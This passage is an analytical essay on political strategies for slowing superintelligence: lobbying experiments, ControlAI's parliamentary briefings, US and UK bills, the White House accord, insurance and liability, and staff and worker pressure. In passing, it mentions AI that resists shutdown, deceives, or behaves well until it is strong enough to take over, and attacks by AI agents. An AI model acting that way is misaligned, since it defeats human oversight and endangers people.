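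### Who gives the briefing

Legislators may also discount information from people who want something from them. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed some legislators in person, and a member of the legislature's staff gave the same information to others. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges sent research by email or post and asked legislators to tweet their support for education funding.

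| How often legislators publicly backed a proposal | Comparison group | Information from a lobbyist | Information from staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
| College programmes, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% | not tested |
| College programmes, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% | not tested |
| Student aid, 2018 | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The lobbyists had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. The staff member's effect shrank to about four points once Camp and colleagues allowed for the particular bills each person had covered, but it remained positive. Tweets were so rare that the last three experiments would probably have missed a small effect. The first experiment is the most relevant to AI because the veteran resembled many AI safety campaigners. He knew his subject, cared about it and had good access, but he had no detectable effect with information that worked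 better when it came from someone neutral.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, has tried something close to Leake's plan of explaining the danger, but with legislators instead of company heads. García Martínez, who leads the group's work with British parliamentarians and started without any contacts in Parliament, describes the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She meets a politician, usually with one colleague, to explain the danger, answer questions and ask the politician to sign a public statement.

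The signers of ControlAI's statement declare that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and call on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. They note that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. ControlAI showed a draft to some MPs and parliamentary staff, who warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 politicians had signed by February 2026.

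Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and the rest to their staff. About 42% were for members of the House of Commons, 35% for members of the House of Lords, and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get. Once there were 40 or 50, they began introducing colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange.

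By 5 May 2026, the campaign had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the other legislatures, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. They count sixteen months of campaigning from December 2024, but García Martínez dates her first briefings to September 2024, which would make it about twenty. About three full-time staff did the work.

These are ControlAI's own figures. Both assessors belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and they declare this conflict of interest. They report more than 160 meetings and say that about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the cause signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so many of the 125 must have come from people who signed without a briefing or already agreed. There was also no comparison group. Politicians who accept a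 meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, so the success rate is weak evidence of how a reluctant minister would respond.

The results still look better than Camp and colleagues' experiments suggest an outside advocate would achieve. One possible reason is that most British politicians had no settled opinion about superintelligence. García Martínez found that they were very surprised to learn that nobody programs AI systems to deceive people or resist being shut down. She thinks support then spread from one parliamentarian to another. This is plausible, but Coppock thought he had found the same kind of effect in New Mexico and then had to withdraw the finding.

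Most of these politicians risked little by signing, because they were asking the government to keep an existing promise without committing themselves to a particular law. The first few risked looking foolish, but that risk fell as more people signed. Members of the House of Lords risked even less, because they never face an election. Many are around 70, so by the earlier calculations they also have less selfish reason than younger people to fear an extinction decades away. Their support is probably better evidence that they care about the country than that they fear for themselves.

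One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez took this as a reason to suggest practical steps earlier in the conversation. The question also points to a limit on what persuading individual legislators can achieve, since most have very little power on their own even if they accept everything they hear.

### From signatures to a bill

Some supporters did take further steps. In January 2026, the House of Lords held two debates that touched on superintelligence, one of them about an international moratorium. In March, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. The Commons had not considered it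 when lgonza's assessment appeared.

Sobel went further on 8 September by introducing a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in Britain. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to seek an international agreement when Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel had used a procedure that gives an ordinary MP a few minutes to argue for a new law, and such bills seldom pass without the government's help. The bill's next debate was due on 13 November.

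The letter's signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. People who have left office can say what they think, while serving ministers have to support the government's policy or resign. Some current ministers may privately agree with the letter, but we can't tell.

Ministers also hear far more from the AI industry than from ControlAI. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, public records show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. ControlAI concentrated on ordinary members of Parliament, so this is not a fair comparison of effort, and ministers have good reasons to meet large employers. But it means that ministers, who can propose government bills,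 had heard much less of ControlAI's case than the people who signed its statement.

The government had not settled on an alternative by October. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described it as struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had meanwhile called for an AI safety law and a new body to regulate the whole AI supply chain. The committee was concerned about rights, and a minister could act on that concern without believing that superintelligence might kill anyone.

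lgonza compares ControlAI's campaign with an older one that succeeded more fully, Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" for a climate law. The Big Ask began in May 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. That campaign had far more staff and volunteers, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was real. ControlAI started with much less and recruited quickly, but the Big Ask had a government bill by the same stage, about 18 months in.

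### Congress and the industry's lobbyists

Accounts from Washington suggest that many American legislators also lacked basic information. Mass_Driver, a pseudonymous advocate quoted by García Martínez, met congressional offices in late 2024 and early 2025. At least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. One member of Congress didn't know that the inner workings of a large language model are hard to interpret, and the director of a member's district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. Mass_Driver chose these examples to argue for more advocacy, so they may not be typical. ControlAI, with little more than one full-time person on the work, briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices in about nine months.

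In 2024, four technology companies employed 299 federal lobbyists: 126 for Amazon, 90 for Alphabet, 65 for Meta and 18 for OpenAI. Most of these companies have many other interests in Washington, so only some of their lobbying concerned AI. Ahead of the November 2026 midterms, technology companies and investors prepared to spend up to $200 million to unseat politicians they considered too unfriendly to AI development. The money would go through two new super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns.

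Hiring 299 lobbyists may be a good investment even if lobbyists' information has as little effect as Camp and colleagues found. Their experiments tested only research and briefings, not donations or the threat of paying for an opponent's advertisements. That threat could work even on a legislator who fully believes a briefing about extinction, because losing an election is a more immediate and more certain danger.

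Many legislators did not know the facts, as the liberal-market model would suggest, and companies were ready to punish legislators who acted on them, as the class-interest model would suggest. Advocates who inform legislators may make this punishment more likely, since a company has no reason to spend money against a legislator who has never thought about AI.

### The White House accord

President Trump responded to the summer's AI incidents with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. Their signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

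1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or might break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

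The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the accord created no new legal requirements, and none of the four layers limits how capable a model can be or how quickly a company can build the next one. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety concerns raised by people inside the company months before the summer's attacks. A second internal team and a board committee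 might have caught this, but only if the executives had listened to them.

The president's motives are hard to connect with a fear of extinction. According to Basu, Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. By the earlier calculations, an 80-year-old who hopes to be remembered for AI has unusually weak selfish reasons to slow it down. The accord let him respond to public alarm without giving up that ambition, and it required little of the companies. It is therefore poor evidence that any participant had accepted the self-interest argument. The accord may still do some good if outside auditors find problems that companies would have missed or hidden.

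### The bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want much stronger measures. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported in September that American and British legislators had introduced bills to ban superintelligence as more people came to fear that AI could escape human control.

Three other major proposals would regulate frontier AI without banning it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. None had become law by late 2026.

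Three proposals in Congress differ in how much they would require of AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm other people through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which makes it the closest of the three to a law on the pace of AI development. It is still a discussion draft, and one Republican supports it.

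Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Amodei was right in September that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year, those measures could come too late for the danger they were meant to address. The delay would also give companies time to train their largest models before the limits began. A legislator who took the shortest forecasts seriously would want at least some of the powers to start immediately.

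### What China's government says

Chinese policy documents express both an ambition to lead in AI and a concern that it could escape control. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world centre of AI innovation by 2030. In October 2023 the government issued its Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also asserts every country's equal right to develop AI and opposes using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to hold others back, a clear reference to American limits on chip exports.

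China's most direct official statement of the danger is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024. It warns that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Chinese officials have therefore put the central premise of the self-interest argument in writing, but only in non-binding guidance. China's binding rules on chatbots require companies to assess and register public services before release, though they largely address political content and social stability.

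In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no inspections and required neither country to give up anything it wanted, since no government is keen to let a machine start a nuclear war. Like the partial test ban, the agreement was easy to reach, but it showed that the two governments could name a shared danger from AI.

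China's public response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. According to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI and serve nobody's interest. The essay treated a Chinese lead as a serious danger, so Guo may have been objecting to that rather than to its call to slow down. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi also used the 2023 initiative's phrase about AI always remaining under human control. The initiative uses the phrase as an instruction to developers. If Xi meant it as a prediction, as the magazine suggests, it is closer to reassurance than to a warning.

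These documents suggest that Chinese leaders know the argument and that their officials have found it serious enough to publish. They do not show whether Xi thinks AI could kill him, because governments write such documents partly for foreign readers, and China would benefit from rules that constrained the American companies ahead of it.

### Whether the warning makes AI look worth having

Warning a government that superintelligence could overpower every army on Earth may persuade it to build superintelligence first. Churchill first reacted to the atomic bomb in this way, and recent American policy offers some support for the worry. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by describing the United States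 as in a race for global dominance in AI. Stanisland Magazine reported that when warnings about AI multiplied in September 2026, Trump played down the fears and said the United States was ahead of China.

The documents show that leaders see AI as a source of power, but not that they learned this from warnings about extinction. Governments wanted powerful AI before many politicians had heard those warnings. China set its AI goal for 2030 in 2017, and the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Economic growth and ordinary military uses are enough to explain both decisions. China has since also put a lot of effort into spreading AI through factories and public services, which a government interested only in reaching superintelligence first would have less reason to do.

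ControlAI's campaign is the best evidence against the worry that telling leaders how powerful superintelligence would be will make them want to build it. British politicians heard that message, and dozens of them asked for a ban rather than a British project to build superintelligence. The briefings may have helped by separating specialised AI, which the campaign statement praises, from superintelligence, which it presents only as a threat. But Britain is unlikely to win a race against the United States and China, so it has an obvious interest in stopping one. American and Chinese leaders face a stronger temptation to build superintelligence because their countries have a better chance of winning.

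The usual reply to officials who see superintelligence as a weapon is that a weapon nobody can control is useless to its owner. Suppose a government values sole possession of a controlled superintelligence at 100 and losing control of one at −1,000. If no one else is building one, the government should build only if it thinks its chance of keeping control is above about 91%. An official who accepted that superintelligence would be powerful and hard to control would therefore have a good reason not to build it.

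This reply works less well if a rival will build a superintelligence regardless. The government then risks the loss whether or not it builds one, as in Tan's model, so the reply supports an agreement with the rival rather than stopping alone. The reply also depends on officials believing both that a superintelligence would be powerful and that it would be hard to control. They can see the power in every new model, but experts still dispute how hard control will be. A briefing that convinces an official only of the power probably does harm.

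Officials could read the OpenAI incident in the summer of 2026 as a good demonstration of poor control or of hacking ability, and a defence ministry might reasonably take an interest in the hacking ability.

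## Changing the interests of the powerful instead of their beliefs

Officials who learn how powerful superintelligence could be may want it more, and a chief executive who believes it is dangerous may still be unable to unilaterally stop developing it. Some scholars and campaigners therefore prefer to change what powerful actors gain or lose by continuing, whatever those actors believe.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

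The head of an AI company may accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but give it little weight, because it is uncertain and perhaps years away, while revenue arrives every month. Compulsory insurance would turn part of the danger into a present cost, because premiums "draw the expected losses forward" (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). If an insurer sees a 1% chance each year of having to pay out $20 billion, it must charge at least $200 million a year to cover the expected loss, and it can charge less once the company becomes safer.

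The argument from self-interest assumes that the actor weighs the danger above the gains. Charging the company for the risk would make that assumption hold, because its head would have to pay even if they thought the 1% estimate absurd. Such a charge is the liberal-market model's usual remedy for an externality.

Ordinary lawsuits should have a similar effect, but a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, and could halve that chance by spending $1 billion a year on precautions. The precautions would save the public $2.5 billion a year on average, but would save the company only about $100 million a year in liability.

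| What the company pays for | Average yearly cost at 1% risk | At 0.5% risk | Saved by the precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage up to the value of its assets | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| The same, plus premiums for $20 billion of insurance | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| All the damage | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

Without insurance, the company would spend $1 billion to save $100 million, so it takes the risk. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. It has no reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because the payout would go to the victims and the company would go bankrupt anyway. Trout puts the limit of commercial cover at about $20 billion. In this example, that much insurance doubles what the company gains by taking precautions, but the gain is still far below their cost.

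Trout was surprised to conclude that bankruptcy is not the AI industry's main problem. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so a $20 billion judgment probably wouldn't bankrupt them, though it could bankrupt a start-up. Trout also doubts that Altman or Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. The race for market share and founders' overconfidence seem to matter at least as much.

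An insurer could address the race by setting the same conditions for every competitor. Trout proposes requiring each of the few companies at the frontier to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and barring them from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million, so the companies could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear power operators did. If they failed to, the government could force insurers to share the risk. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so each has a reason to check that the others are careful. One company's restraint would also achieve more, because its rivals would have to take the same precautions.

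The premiums alone would be a weak incentive. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest prices of 6–10% of the sum insured. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, while OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion in 2025. Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from the insurer's conditions. Trout warns that if courts only ask whether a company met industry standards, an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit its payouts by keeping those standards low. Strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not careless, would remove that incentive. Anyone who accepts the class-interest model would still doubt that an insurer owned by the companies would set strict conditions for them.

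### Why nobody can insure against extinction

Insurers need a limit on the largest possible loss, which is one of the criteria for insurability in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). Extinction has no such limit, and would leave no insurer to pay and nobody to make a claim. Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes will also make extinction less likely. That seems reasonable for an AI that escapes during testing and causes damage that people notice, but less so for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over.

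Trout's earlier *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government charge companies for risks that no insurer will accept. For extinction, the charge would in effect be a tax, which the government could spend on safety. If a life is worth $10 million, the figure that Jones took from US agencies, a one-in-100,000 chance each year of killing every American comes to about $34 billion a year. A company facing that bill would have a strong financial incentive to dispute the risk estimate.

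*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's alternative, which is to make companies pay extra for near misses. If an accident did $100 million of damage but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion, the court would add $1 billion in punitive damages. The company would have to pay before a larger catastrophe, which might leave no court to collect damages. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 would be an obvious test case.

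Insurance can also help a dangerous industry grow. Under American law, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Trout and colleagues count this arrangement as a success partly because it gave power companies the confidence to build reactors. Someone who wants AI development to slow down might see that effect as a drawback.

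Liability also lasts only as long as politicians support it. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Trump administration was embracing lawsuits as a way to enforce AI safety. A month later, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the president's AI task force wanted to relax liability so that companies would disclose more. The class-interest model would predict this retreat, but the stated reason is serious, because Trout and colleagues warn that companies that fear lawsuits may hide what they learn from accidents.

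### What scarce staff can demand

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It launched with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later had 1,171. The signatories warned that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

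They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Their statement left open whether to use those tools to slow down, so the headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) went further than they did.

Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, so it was hardly a revolt against company leaders. Rivals in an assurance game need common knowledge to coordinate, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to do so.

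The staff could have asked for much more. Trout points out that AI start-ups' assets are largely intangible property and their employees' skills, and that California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. OpenAI's staff got Altman back in 2023 because more than 700 of them threatened to leave together. A researcher who resigns alone gives up a salary and barely slows the company. Staff could avoid this by pledging to stop work on a particular kind of system only if, say, half their colleagues did the same.

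Such a threat would help satisfy the premise that a leader must be free to act, because a chief executive who wanted to slow down could tell investors that the alternative was to lose the research team. It would also make racing less profitable for a chief executive who didn't want to slow down. Under the class-interest model, this is the reason to strike, but the model also explains why AI researchers seldom threaten to do so. Many own shares in their companies, as OpenAI's staff did when they brought Altman back. *Pacing the Frontier* contains no threat to stop work.

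These employees may also lose their bargaining power. Once AI can do most AI research, companies will need them much less, so a walkout would be most effective before the acceleration the employees are warning about.

Even one person can sometimes put pressure on a company from outside. Rozen (2026), in *Lawmakers Call for New AI Rules After Anthropic Researchers' Safety Warnings*, reported that members of Congress called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher went public in September. But legislators can ignore a warning more easily than a company can ignore the loss of its researchers.

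### Using anger about jobs to win a ban

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose trying to stop frontier AI by mobilising workers who lose their jobs to it. The workers would not have to care about extinction, because if they forced governments to ban research into more powerful AI, the ban would also protect everyone from superintelligence. Politicians would act because they feared losing office, and an international ban would bind rivals too. The plan closely follows the class-interest model and resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's account of how the threat of revolution won poorer people the vote.

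Sterri and Skjelbred offer their proposal as an alternative to one by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who would let AI accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch they can fix, whereas mass unemployment would be harder to explain away. A very large accident might come too late, and a deceptive AI might cause no accidents until it was strong enough to take over.

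The plan works only if the jobs disappear quickly. If they disappear gradually, many people will find other work, governments can calm the rest with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not learning new skills. A sudden shock would give workers a common cause, perhaps one shared with small business owners.

This leads Sterri and Skjelbred to suggest that campaigners might, in the short run, have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. They admit that this is "ethically dubious". It would also be hard to carry out. Workers would not trust people who had helped to eliminate their jobs, so one group of campaigners would have to speed up automation while another organised the workers who lost their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that the plan could undermine itself if the public found out about it, and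 publishing it makes that more likely.

They also acknowledge that mass unemployment could strengthen authoritarian movements, which would make an international ban harder to agree on, and could leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI.

Dangerous AI might also arrive before mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors won't keep paying for new models unless earlier ones make money, so AI should replace many workers before it threatens humanity. I find this unconvincing, because investors have supported loss-making AI companies for years, and companies can use a new system to build its successor before selling it to anyone. Workers might also settle for less than a ban. If a government offered them a secure income, many would have little reason to keep fighting over AI research.

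### A broader movement and the fear of distraction

Transformer makes a less drastic case for mobilising the public. Safety campaigners would join people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, because customers, workers, investors and voters have the most power over large companies. There are few campaigners on their own, and a March 2026 protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office drew a couple of hundred people at most.

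The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a coalition would end up dropping extinction from its demands. The worry is reasonable, since existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in a poll cited by Transformer. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised groups will decide what the laws contain. If so, campaigners will probably lose more influence by staying out of the coalition than by joining and having to compromise.

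Other critics fear the opposite, that talk of extinction will distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments in 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing.

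Reading about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result. The difference did not appear in the larger third experiment. All the groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

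A coalition can therefore probably mention extinction without making its members care less about their jobs. But the experiments measured people's opinions just after they read a few headlines, so they don't show that fear of extinction would bring anyone to a protest. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that talk of extinction could still influence funding and regulators' attention. Kayser-Bril's complaint about European politicians concerned this kind of influence, which a survey of the public cannot measure.

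### Condemning developers or talking to them

Some campaigners want to make building advanced AI shameful. They argue that people morally judge other people, not abstract forces such as competition, and that someone who warns that developers may kill everybody's children sounds insincere if they treat those developers as respected colleagues. They add that a decade of friendly contact has failed to slow the companies down. Stigma would hurt researchers personally now, and could make it harder for companies to hire.

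Others would condemn the work but not call the workers evil. People can leave a project they have come to regret, but they will find it much harder to make peace with critics who consider them monsters. When someone brought up the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in one such argument online, an OpenAI safety researcher replied that these comparisons did not make him want to talk to the people making them. One reaction proves little, but safety staff are among the employees most likely to listen to a warning, and stigma could drive them out first.

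In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, Yudkowsky and Soares advise governments not to rely on the consent of company heads. They argue that if Altman tried to close OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him. Even if he succeeded, they say, another developer would carry on. They recommend that officials consult experts on chips, data centres and inspections, and give AI companies no veto.

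If they are right, shaming executives and befriending them both matter less than either camp thinks. But officials still need to know what unreleased models can do, and until a law gives inspectors access, officials depend on companies that are willing to tell them.

### When pressure helps persuasion

Persuasion and pressure can work together, as they did when DuPont gave up CFCs. A company head who believes AI is dangerous may likewise need a threatened law or walkout to justify a slowdown to the board. Persuasion also matters after a law passes, because executives who see no danger will look for ways around the law.

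Pressure can also make opponents organise. By spring 2026, Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer. Kalecki would have expected executives to fight hardest against demands that threatened their control. Bénabou's "curse of Cassandra" is another reason for people who have already invested in AI to resist.

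Violent attacks make it easier for companies to dismiss peaceful critics as dangerous. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk. The campaign group PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer plausibly suggests that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence.

The effect of pressure also depends on which company it targets. The March protesters went to Anthropic, whose leaders already talked about the danger more than most. A boycott or walkout there might slow Anthropic while less worried rivals carried on, and its staff and customers might move to those rivals. Liability, compulsory insurance and a legal ban are harder to bring about than a protest, but they can apply to every company at once.
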